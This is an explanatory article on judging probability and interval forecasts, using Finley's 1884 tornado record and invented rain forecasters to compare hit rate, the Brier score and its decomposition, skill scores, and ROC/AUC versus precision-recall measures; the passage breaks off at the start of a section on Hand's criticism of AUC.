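# Judging Probability and Interval Forecasts: Brier Score, AUC, Calibration and Coverage

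## What can be right or wrong about a probability forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is, such as 0.3 for rain tomorrow or 0.05 for a patient's death within the year. For a quantity, the forecaster can instead give a range and the probability that it will contain the true value. Weather services, doctors, epidemiologists and AI systems all make forecasts in these forms. Judging how good the forecasts were, which meteorologists call forecast verification, can be done in several ways that do not always agree. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, traces the first serious discussion of verification to 1884 and to a US Army sergeant who predicted tornadoes.

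### Finley's tornado forecasts

J. P. Finley served in the Army's Signal Corps. From March to May 1884 he declared, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. If one reads these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado", as Finley did, his three months come to this:

| Finley's call | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
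|---|---|---|---|
| "Tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "No tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

He was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. That share of yes/no calls that were right is the hit rate. (The term is slippery. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Hazards Assessment Verification for Severe Storms* (2008) has it in this sense, but many meteorologists use it for the share of events that the forecaster called in advance, which for Finley is 28 out of 51, or 55%.)

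Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. He thought the work encouraging but pointed out that anyone could beat Finley's percentages "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornado every time (transcribed in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*). He was right, since 2,752 of the 2,803 cases had no tornado, and always predicting none would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

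The problem here is the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. For Finley's tornadoes it was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. Someone who never predicts a tornado makes 51 mistakes. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times, which removed 28 of those mistakes but added 72 new ones, for a total of 95. Predicting an event raises the hit rate only if the prediction is more likely than not to come true, and with an event this rare, a forecaster may hardly ever be able to make such a prediction.

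Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines Finley tossing a coin for each of his tornado calls and keeping the call only on heads. About 14 correct calls and 37 false alarms would remain. Discarding half of his warnings at random would have raised his hit rate to 97.4%.

Yet Finley had some ability to tell when a tornado was more likely. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts, a ratio of about thirty to one. If he had assigned his 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 cases, he could have expected about two to come true, not 28. He may have done somewhat better than the table shows. He complained that some 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, and Stephenson thinks that this shortage, more than any serious fault in the method, explains why he forecast about twice as many tornadoes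 as were recorded.

Gilbert and others soon proposed replacements for the hit rate. Gilbert's measure removes the successes expected by chance, ignores the easy "no tornado" successes, and gives Finley 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (0.549) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had forecast one (0.026), which gives 0.523. The same table therefore yields 0.966, 0.523 or 0.216, depending on the measure. Looking back on the dispute in 1893, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen thought that no single number for the worth of a prediction could be beyond criticism. Murphy largely agreed a century later, because the full table of forecasts against outcomes contains all the information and any single number drawn from it leaves some out.

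### Why a single forecast can hardly be wrong

Finley could choose between two phrases, and neither could express "probably not, but far more likely than usual", which is roughly what his tornado calls meant. He could have expressed this with numerical probabilities. In hindsight, 0.28 for the hundred tornado calls and 0.01 for the rest would have matched the record well. Weather forecasters began using numerical probabilities only later, and the earliest examples Murphy could find were those W. E. Cooke reported from Western Australia in 1906.

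A drawback of probability forecasts is that a single forecast is neither strictly correct nor strictly incorrect unless it was 0% or 100%. Hess (2025) makes this point in *Radar Maxima* while testing heavy-rain forecasts for the German weather service. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 and it rains. That is mild evidence against the forecaster, since a rival who said 0.7 now looks better. But it should rain after one in five such forecasts, and this may have been one of those times.

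It takes many cases to judge a forecaster's probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 on five independent occasions, and it happens on three of them. That is 60% instead of 80%, but if 0.8 was the right probability each time, a result that low or lower would still occur about one time in four. If the event happened on 60 of 100 such occasions, the chance of a result that low or lower would be below one in a hundred thousand. People can therefore check only whether a set of probability forecasts is good, and every measure of forecast quality summarises such a set.

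### Four forecasters and a hundred days

A small invented example shows what there is to summarise. Over 100 days it rains on 50. A forecaster who looks at the sky each morning sorts the days into 50 "likely" days, of which 40 turn out wet, and 50 "unlikely" days, of which 10 turn out wet. Three people turn this sorting into probabilities, each in their own way, and a fourth ignores it:

| Forecaster | On the 50 "likely" days (40 wet) | On the 50 "unlikely" days (10 wet) |
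|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibrated | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Shrunken | 0.008 | 0.002 |

Shrunken's probabilities are Calibrated's divided by 100. The base rate is 0.5, so always saying "dry" would give a hit rate of only 50%, and the problem with Finley's hit rate doesn't arise here.

Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Calibrated meets this standard, since 80% of the days it gave 0.8 were wet, as were 20% of the days it gave 0.2. Overconfident is not calibrated, because rain fell on 80% of the days it gave 0.99 and on 20% of the days it gave 0.01. Shrunken is much further off, since rain fell on 80% of the days it gave 0.008 and on 20% of the days it gave 0.002. Constant is also calibrated, because it gave 0.5 every day and half the days were wet. A forecaster can achieve this by knowing only the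 base rate, with no information about the weather on a particular day.

Constant lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. Calibrated, Overconfident and Shrunken discriminate equally well because they rank the days in the same order. They differ only in the probabilities they give to the two groups of days.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcome. For a yes/no event, it is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Overconfident is sharper than Calibrated, and Calibrated is sharper than Constant. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. One can therefore measure a forecaster's sharpness before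 any outcomes are known. For the same reason, sharpness has no value by itself, since forecasters can make their forecasts as sharp as they like by exaggerating.

The same distinctions apply to forecasts of quantities. A prediction interval is a range that the forecaster states will contain the outcome with a given probability, such as 90%. Its counterpart to calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside, and its sharpness is how narrow it is. Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation in which intervals with the same coverage differ in sharpness. If the simulated outcomes are pictured as daily temperatures, measured as departures from the seasonal norm, an expert can foresee part of each departure, and the rest is noise of the same typical size. Their ideal forecaster knows the foreseeable part. Their "climatological" forecaster, who is similar to Constant, knows only how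 temperatures spread out over the long run and issues the same forecast every day. The ideal forecaster's 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7. Over a long run both intervals contain 90% of the outcomes, so coverage alone cannot distinguish the two forecasters.

### When to act on a probability

Suppose someone uses a forecast to decide whether to take precautions against an event. Precautions cost C whether or not the event happens, and going without them costs L if it does. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Taking precautions is therefore cheaper when p is greater than C/L, which is called the decision threshold.

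Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes a case from the US National Weather Service office at State College, Pennsylvania. In December 2008 an institution there faced a forecast of three to five inches of snow overnight. Clearing it would cost $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime, and having to close would cost more than $1 million, so the threshold for paying the overtime was a probability of about 0.4%. The chance of more than three inches was about 40%. About one inch fell. Paying for the overtime was clearly right, although the forecaster felt he had failed. Grumm's 40% assumed that all the precipitation would be snow, which was in some doubt, but even a 4% chance would have been ten times the threshold.

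Few users have such an extreme threshold. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) takes a threshold of one in ten as typical of people who rely on weather warnings.

Judging Finley by his hit rate was odd because the hit rate treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad. That makes sense only for someone whose threshold for acting is a probability of one half, and hardly anyone in the path of a tornado has that threshold.

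In 1890, a few years after Finley's paper, a writer named Nichols argued that the more serious an event is, the lower the probability needed to justify a warning. Murphy quotes him at length.

Suppose people took precautions exactly when Finley said "tornado", and that the precautions averted the whole loss. Their total cost would have been 100C + 23L, against 51L for people who never took precautions. Following his forecasts was therefore better than never taking precautions for anyone with a threshold below 0.28, and better than always taking them for anyone with a threshold above about 0.009. For users between those limits, including Stephenson's typical user, Finley's forecasts were more useful than a constant forecast of "no tornado", even though his hit rate was lower.

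### Which measure should come first

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three meanings of "good": the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, it matches what happens, or it benefits the people who use it. A measure can undermine the first by tempting forecasters to report something other than what they believe. Nobody in the 1880s seems to have worried about this, but it is the starting point for those who would judge forecasts by a single proper score, whose expected value is best when forecasters report their actual beliefs. The Brier score is the best-known example of a proper score.

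Others judge forecasts only by ranking, that is, by whether wet days received higher probabilities than dry ones. By this standard, Calibrated, Overconfident and Shrunken are equally good. People who put calibration first strongly disagree about Shrunken, but calibration alone does not explain what is wrong with Constant. For interval forecasts, people who put calibration first check coverage, then prefer the forecaster with the narrower ranges among those who pass.

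The remaining view is that forecasts should be judged by the decisions they lead to. Someone with a threshold of 0.1 for carrying an umbrella who trusted Shrunken would never carry one, even though it rains every other day. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) applies this view to current weather models, both conventional numerical and machine-learning, using decision tasks from agriculture, civil protection and renewable energy. One of its aims is to find out how far good calibration leads to good decisions.

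## The case for judging by one proper score: the Brier score

By 1950 meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes two ways forecasters could respond to the scoring systems of the time. They could ignore the score, or they could choose forecasts to improve it, since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, called the second response "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought, and he believed this was possible if they stated probabilities.

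Researchers in the tradition that began with Brier's three-page paper judge forecasts first by a single proper score. Such a score rewards honest reports, and it gets worse when either calibration or discrimination is poor.

### The squared error of a probability

The Brier score is the average of (p − x)² over all cases, where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A single forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A perfect forecast scores 0, certainty in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

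Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for every category, so "rain" and "no rain" both count. It runs from 0 to 2 and, for yes/no events, is exactly twice the modern score. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecasts score 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to say 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42. On the modern scale, used from here on, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

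If a forecaster says only 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of wrong calls. Finley's tornado calls, treated as 0s and 1s, score 95/2,803 = 0.034, while never predicting a tornado scores 0.018, so Gilbert's objection still holds. But if Finley had given the hindsight probabilities of 0.28 for his tornado calls and 0.01 for the rest, he would have scored 0.0153, which beats both "never" and a constant forecast of the base rate (0.0179). The Brier score can therefore reflect skill that the hit rate missed, as long as the forecaster can give probabilities.

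### Why honesty is the best policy

Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Brier wrote that anyone who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to score 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.9, and 0.30 by reporting 1.

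The probability q can be the forecaster's belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson prefer this reading in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, and think it misleading to call q the true probability, because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event. Under this reading, the proof is about incentives. The algebra also holds if q is the event's long-run frequency under given conditions, and the proof then shows that nobody can beat a forecaster who knows and reports those frequencies. This second reading matters for computer models. A weather model can't be tempted to hedge, but an improper score could still lead its developers to choose a worse version over a better one.

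The absolute error, |p − x|, is a natural alternative and has the same defect. Its expected value, q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q), is linear in p, so the best report is 0 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above it. With q = 0.7, the honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has 0.30. Finley's tornado calls came true 28% of the time, so to minimize the absolute error he should have said 0 every day, which is Gilbert's constant forecast. Of the four rain forecasters, the absolute error puts Overconfident (0.206) well ahead of Calibrated (0.32), and even puts Shrunken (0.498) slightly ahead of Constant (0.5).

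The hit rate treats a probability above one half as a call of "rain" and measures how often those calls are right. Forecasters can't expect to raise their hit rate by reporting a probability they don't believe, but often doing so won't lower it. Calibrated and Overconfident both get 80%, although one says 0.8 and the other 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore class this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper.

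The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, which may not be true of someone who gets a prize only for coming first. The incentive against small departures from honesty is also weak, since shading a probability by 0.05 worsens the score by just 0.0025 on average.

### Where proper scores come from

Brier's paper states the idea of propriety more than it proves it, and Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, admits to finding the argument hard to follow. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the modern definition, in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities and carries out whatever experiments the client would think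 worth their cost.

McCarthy's paper gave, without proof, a description of every proper score. (His letter mentions that a colleague later found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers.) L. J. Savage developed the result in 1971 as part of a theory of personal probability, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. It is easiest to state for rewards, where higher is better. Take a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never dips below any of its tangents. Let G′ be its slope, and pay a forecaster who reports p

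- G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens, and
- G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not.

Apart from technical conditions, a scoring rule for yes/no events is proper exactly when it has this form. It is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches.

The tangent to the curve G at p gives the two payments for reporting p. Its height at probability 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects the average of these payments weighted by q and 1 − q, which is the tangent's height at q. Because G is convex, no tangent rises above it, so the forecaster can expect at most G(q), and reporting q achieves this. Conversely, under any payment rule, each possible report corresponds to a straight line. If the rule is proper, the expected reward for honesty at each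 q is the height of the highest line there, so these rewards form a convex curve, as the upper edge of a set of straight lines always does.

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1. The score is −p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(2p − 1) = −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p(1 − p) − p(2p − 1) = −p² if it doesn't. These are the negatives of the squared errors. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9. At 0.7, the curve gives an expected score of −0.21 for an honest report, and the tangent drawn at 0.9 gives −0.25 for the actual report. The gap of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 difference between belief and report.

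Each convex curve gives a proper score (p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the log score, for instance), so there are infinitely many, and propriety alone doesn't determine which to use. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, for yes/no events, only the Brier score and its rescaled versions are symmetric, meaning that reporting p when the probability is q worsens the average score as much as reporting q when the probability is p. Someone who worries about rare disasters may not want this symmetry, because it treats reporting 0.001 when the probability is 0.1 as no worse than reporting 0.1 when the probability is 0.001.

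### How calibration and discrimination enter one number

The second part of the tradition's case rests on a formula from Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. One can derive it by reusing the algebra of the propriety proof. Sort the cases into groups that received the same probability. In group k the forecaster said p_k, and the event happened in a share o_k of the cases. With o_k in the place of q, the average score within the group is exactly

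(p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

Now average over the groups, giving each a weight in proportion to its size, and let b be the base rate. The average of o_k² equals b² plus the average of (o_k − b)², just as the mean of any squares is the square of the mean plus the variance. The average of o_k(1 − o_k) is therefore b(1 − b) minus the average of (o_k − b)², and the whole score becomes

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

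where reliability is the average of (p_k − o_k)², resolution is the average of (o_k − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b).

Reliability is an awkward name, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0 and higher values are worse. It measures miscalibration. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in how often the event happened, and more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so forecasters can do nothing about it. The four rain forecasters come out like this:

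| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| Shrunken | 0.333 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.493 |

Calibrated, Overconfident and Shrunken all have a resolution of 0.09 because they sort the days into the same two groups, with 80% and 20% wet days, each 0.3 away from the base rate. Overconfident's probabilities are off by 0.19 in both groups, so its miscalibration is 0.19², or 0.036. Shrunken's are off by 0.792 and 0.198, so its miscalibration is the average of the two squares, 0.333. Constant has no miscalibration, but it also has no resolution to subtract.

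Resolution is close to discrimination but not quite the same. A forecaster who mixes up the labels and says 0.2 on the "likely" days and 0.8 on the "unlikely" ones still has a resolution of 0.09, because the sorting carries the same information about rain. The mistake shows up in reliability, which is 0.36, and the total Brier score of 0.52 is worse than Shrunken's.

The table also shows that a lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration. Overconfident scores better than Constant, although of the two only Constant is calibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) describes misunderstandings of the score as "not uncommon" in clinical research, where it is a common measure of the overall performance of prediction models.

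Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the ones the forecaster issued, a recalibrated set in which each group gets its observed frequency, and a reference set that always gives the base rate. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, which for Overconfident is 0.196 − 0.16 = 0.036. Resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score, which is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Reliability is thus how much relabelling the forecasts with hindsight would have lowered the score, and resolution is how much the relabelled forecasts improve on always giving the base rate.

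Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, splits into the same three kinds of terms. He also connects resolution to how well informed a forecaster is, which he defines without using scores. One forecaster is at least as well informed as another if the first could imitate the second's record by adding randomness to their own forecasts. The better-informed forecaster then has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

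In the example of Finley's table, the real Finley could imitate Stephenson's coin-tossing Finley by discarding information, but the coin-tosser couldn't get that information back. If each group of calls is assigned its observed frequency as a probability, the Brier score is 0.0153 for the real Finley and 0.0166 for the coin-tosser. Unlike the hit rate, the proper score gets worse when the forecaster discards information, as it should. Bröcker regards this agreement with independent standards as a justification for measuring forecast quality by proper scores.

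### Bins and small groups

The decomposition is exact when a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities many times each, which statistical models rarely do. If every forecast is a different number, such as 0.6183, the formula still adds up but its terms are useless, because each group holds one case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, as if the forecaster could tell every wet day from every dry one, and reliability equals the entire Brier score.

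The usual remedy is to group the probabilities into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and use the average forecast in each bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the three terms then generally don't add up to the Brier score. Making up the difference requires two more terms, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for how closely that variation tracks the outcomes. Their example has 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with all the forecasts in a single bin, reliability and resolution were both zero and the three terms added up to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5. The two extra terms were still substantial with five bins or fewer.

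Narrower bins bring back the problem of small groups. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 0.8 on five occasions, the event may well happen on three or on all five, and the expected value of (p_k − o_k)² is 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032. Chance alone therefore produces nearly the same penalty as Overconfident's. Chance differences between groups also inflate resolution, so a sample's decomposition overstates what recalibration could achieve. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* examines this bias.

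Siegert calculates the terms without bins, by fitting a smooth recalibration rule, scoring the recalibrated forecasts, and taking differences between scores. The terms add up exactly to the Brier score, but their sizes depend on the rule. The split between reliability and resolution is also partly a matter of convention. Stephenson and his co-authors count the two within-bin terms as part of resolution, while Siegert's method counts them as part of reliability. These choices don't affect the Brier score itself, which is calculated without grouping the forecasts.

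### The Brier skill score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasting was. Finley's hindsight probabilities score 0.0153, about a tenth of Calibrated's 0.16, mainly because tornadoes are rare and a constant forecast of the base rate already scores 0.0179. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over such a reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score).

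The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones, so higher is better. With the base rate as reference, Calibrated gets 0.36, Overconfident 0.22, Constant 0 and Shrunken −0.97. Finley gets 0.14.

The skill score depends on the reference forecast. In Brier's ten-forecast example, skill is 0.55 against a constant 0.3, the frequency of rain in those ten cases, and 0.57 against a constant 0.2, which he offers as a possible long-run frequency. The difference can be much larger. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures made up to three months ahead, using a score for quantities that is related to the Brier score. The forecasts improved on the long-run distribution of temperatures by 0.079 degrees, but by only 0.043 degrees on a simple prediction from the previous summer, which picks up some of the warming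 trend. He recommends taking as the reference whatever forecast people would use if they had no other.

The choice of reference also affects whether the skill score is proper. If the reference comes from earlier data, its score is a fixed number once the long-run rate is known, and the skill score is as proper as the Brier score. Many people instead take the base rate from the cases they are judging. The divisor then depends on the outcomes, and an error counts for more in a sample where the event is very rare or very common. That gives forecasters a slight reason to hedge. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper for this sort of reason, though Murphy showed that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

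Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give every uninformed forecaster the same score, so zero cannot always mean "no skill". As in the propriety proof, someone who says p every day has an expected Brier score of (p − b)² + b(1 − b), where b is the fraction of days with rain. If it rains on half the days, always saying 0.9 scores 0.41 and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25, although neither forecaster knows anything about a particular day. A score that treated them alike could not penalise the distance between p and b, and that penalty is what makes honest forecasts score best. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that propriety matters more than treating uninformed forecasters equally. A skill of zero therefore means only "as good as this reference", and even a skill score does not make results on different sets of questions fully comparable.

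### The objection that the total hides the fault

Critics of judging by one number can point out that very different forecasters can get almost the same score. Suppose a fifth forecaster sorts the days less well, into halves where it rains 73% and 27% of the time, and states exactly those probabilities. This forecaster's long-run Brier score is 0.197, against 0.196 for Overconfident. Overconfident could improve to 0.16 by saying 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, but the fifth forecaster would need better information about the weather to improve. Zhu and Ebert note more generally that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Someone deciding whom to train, or which model to develop further, would learn little from the two scores.

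Defenders of the Brier score can reply that anyone can report the decomposition beside the total. Overconfident has a reliability of 0.036 and a resolution of 0.09, while the fifth forecaster has 0 and 0.053, which shows that the first is at fault in calibration and the second in resolution. The total is still necessary for choosing between forecasters when one has better calibration and the other better resolution. In the total, 0.01 of reliability always cancels 0.01 of resolution. This equal weighting comes from squared error, which in effect gives equal weight to every decision threshold, and a user with one particular threshold may have reason to reject it.

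Brier paired his score with a check on calibration. Among 85 rain forecasts, he found that rain followed 7% of forecasts below 0.2 and only half of those at 0.8 or above. He advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He added that a good match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gave probabilities close to 0 or 1.

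## The case for judging by ranking: ROC curves and AUC

When Brier advised his forecaster to adjust the scale, he assumed that the forecaster had put the days in a useful order and that only the numbers were wrong. Judging by ranking means looking only at this order, and so only at discrimination. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve.

### Moving the threshold

A forecaster can turn probabilities into yes/no calls by choosing a threshold and calling "rain" on every day whose probability is at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of wet days that get a "rain" call, and specificity is the share of dry days that don't. Lowering the threshold catches more wet days but produces more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold.

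With a threshold above 0.8, Calibrated never calls rain, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. At 0.8, the 50 "likely" days become rain calls. These include 40 of the 50 wet days and 10 of the 50 dry ones, so the curve moves to a sensitivity of 0.8 at a false positive rate of 0.2. At 0.2, every day becomes a rain call, and the curve ends at the top right corner. The area under the straight lines joining these three points is 0.80. Overconfident and Shrunken have the same curve, although they reach the middle point at thresholds of 0.99 and 0.008. Constant's curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5. A perfect ranking has an area of 1.

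Finley's two phrases also give a single point between the corners, with a sensitivity of 0.549 and a false positive rate of 0.026. His AUC is 0.76. For a forecaster with only two phrases, Peirce's measure equals 2 × AUC − 1. Lenders still use this rescaled AUC, which they call the Gini coefficient.

### Counting pairs

AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. It equals the Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of such pairs.

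The rain example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a wet day and a dry day. Calibrated put 40 wet days in the "likely" group and 40 dry days in the "unlikely" group, so 1,600 pairs (0.64) are in the right order. Another 800 pairs (0.32) are ties because both days are in the same group. The remaining 100 pairs are in the wrong order. AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. The counts are the same for Overconfident and for Shrunken, even though Shrunken never gave rain a probability as high as 1%. For Constant, every pair is a tie, so AUC is 0.5.

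AUC separates two forecasters with nearly equal Brier scores. Overconfident has an AUC of 0.80, and the fifth forecaster, whose groups were wet 73% and 27% of the time, has 0.73. Unlike resolution, AUC also penalizes mixing up the two labels, and the forecaster who did so gets only 0.20.

### From radar to machine learning

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the idea to research during the Second World War on detecting signals in noise. The ROC plot appeared in work on radar in the early 1950s. Psychologists soon applied it to human perception, and radiologists adopted it because spotting a blurry tumour on an X-ray is a similar problem. The meteorologist Ian Mason brought it to weather forecasting in 1982, and Kent Spackman proposed it for machine learning in 1989. Several popular machine-learning methods of that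 period produced badly miscalibrated probabilities, so their developers could use a measure that depended only on the order of the predictions.

AUC remains especially common in medicine. Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. AUC was the most common measure for yes/no predictions at the health conference. At the other two, more than half the relevant papers used the hit rate. Fewer than 15% used proper scores such as the Brier score.

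### Why the order might matter most

Many prediction methods produce scores that were never meant as probabilities. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, counts the ability to compare such methods as an advantage of ranking measures. If the scores can be recalibrated later, their order is a better guide than their values to what a method has learned about the cases.

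AUC also doesn't depend mechanically on the base rate, because sensitivity is calculated only from the wet days and specificity only from the dry ones. Suppose the same sorting works equally well in a drier place, with 50 wet days and 450 dry ones. The "likely" group now contains 40 wet days and 90 dry ones, and AUC is still 0.80. If the forecaster states the right frequency for each group, the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.075, even though the sorting is no better.

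This holds only if the extra dry days are as hard to recognise as the others, so AUC still depends on the mix of cases. Adding 50 days from an obvious dry season to the original hundred would raise AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 if the forecaster ranked them all below every other day. Even Constant could reach 0.75 by forecasting 0 in the dry season.

Ranking has its clearest use when a quota decides how many cases get attention. Flores and colleagues give the example of intensive-care beds. A hospital with K free beds would give them to the K patients at highest risk, and dividing every probability by 100 would not change who gets one. If the hospital knows K in advance, it can simply check how many of the top K patients needed a bed. AUC suits the case where K varies. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that if every quota from nobody to everybody is equally likely, the average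 sensitivity is

b/2 + (1 − b) × AUC,

where b is the base rate. For Calibrated this is 0.65, and for Constant it is 0.5. But few users face such a wide range of quotas. A hospital that can only ever admit between 5% and 10% of patients has little reason to care about the order of the bottom half.

### The dispute over rare events

In the drier place, AUC stays at 0.80 even though precision, the share of "rain" calls that come true, falls from 80% to 31%. Some critics consider this a defect of AUC and prefer to look at precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (here called "recall") for every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall.

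*As easy as APC* (2021), a machine-learning paper on time series, makes the usual argument that ROC curves can look far too optimistic when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Finley's AUC of 0.76, for example, looks respectable, yet 72 of his 100 tornado calls were false alarms. These hardly affect the ROC curve because 72 mistakes in 2,752 cases without a tornado give a false positive rate of only 2.6%.

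Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reply that there are no grounds for calling AUC misleading. It measures how well the probabilities separate people with and without the event, and is not meant to show how many alarms will be false or how much harm mistakes do. They add that AUPRC is often lower than AUC because it measures something else, not because AUC overstates performance. AUPRC also depends on the base rate. A random ranking has an expected precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so its AUPRC would be about 0.5 for the hundred rain days and 0.018 for Finley's tornadoes.

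The mathematics supports the view that an event's rarity should not decide the choice between AUC and AUPRC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that correcting the order of two neighbouring cases raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits someone who will act only on the top few cases and for whom false alarms are a serious problem. If misses are the worse mistake, as they often are in medicine, the most important errors are events to which the model assigned low probabilities, and AUPRC gives those errors the least weight, however rare the event is.

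McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which the event is more common. In one simulation, two groups had base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step the program tried 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the best. Selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group but worsened it in the 1% group, while selecting by AUC improved both. Tests on four real data sets gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates, but agreed with the theory where the base rates differed more.

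The choice between AUC and AUPRC matters less when one model's ROC curve lies entirely above the other's, because the same model then scores higher on both. *Resolving power* (2023) explains this and adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small or events are few, which is when people most often recommend them. But ROC curves often cross. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets in which a single method was best throughout on only one of them. Finley's low precision of 28% matters to his users, but he could report it directly, next to the AUC.

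### Hand's criticism

Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, made a deeper objection. AUC summarises performance over many thresholds, and he showed that the weight it gives each one depends on the model being evaluated.

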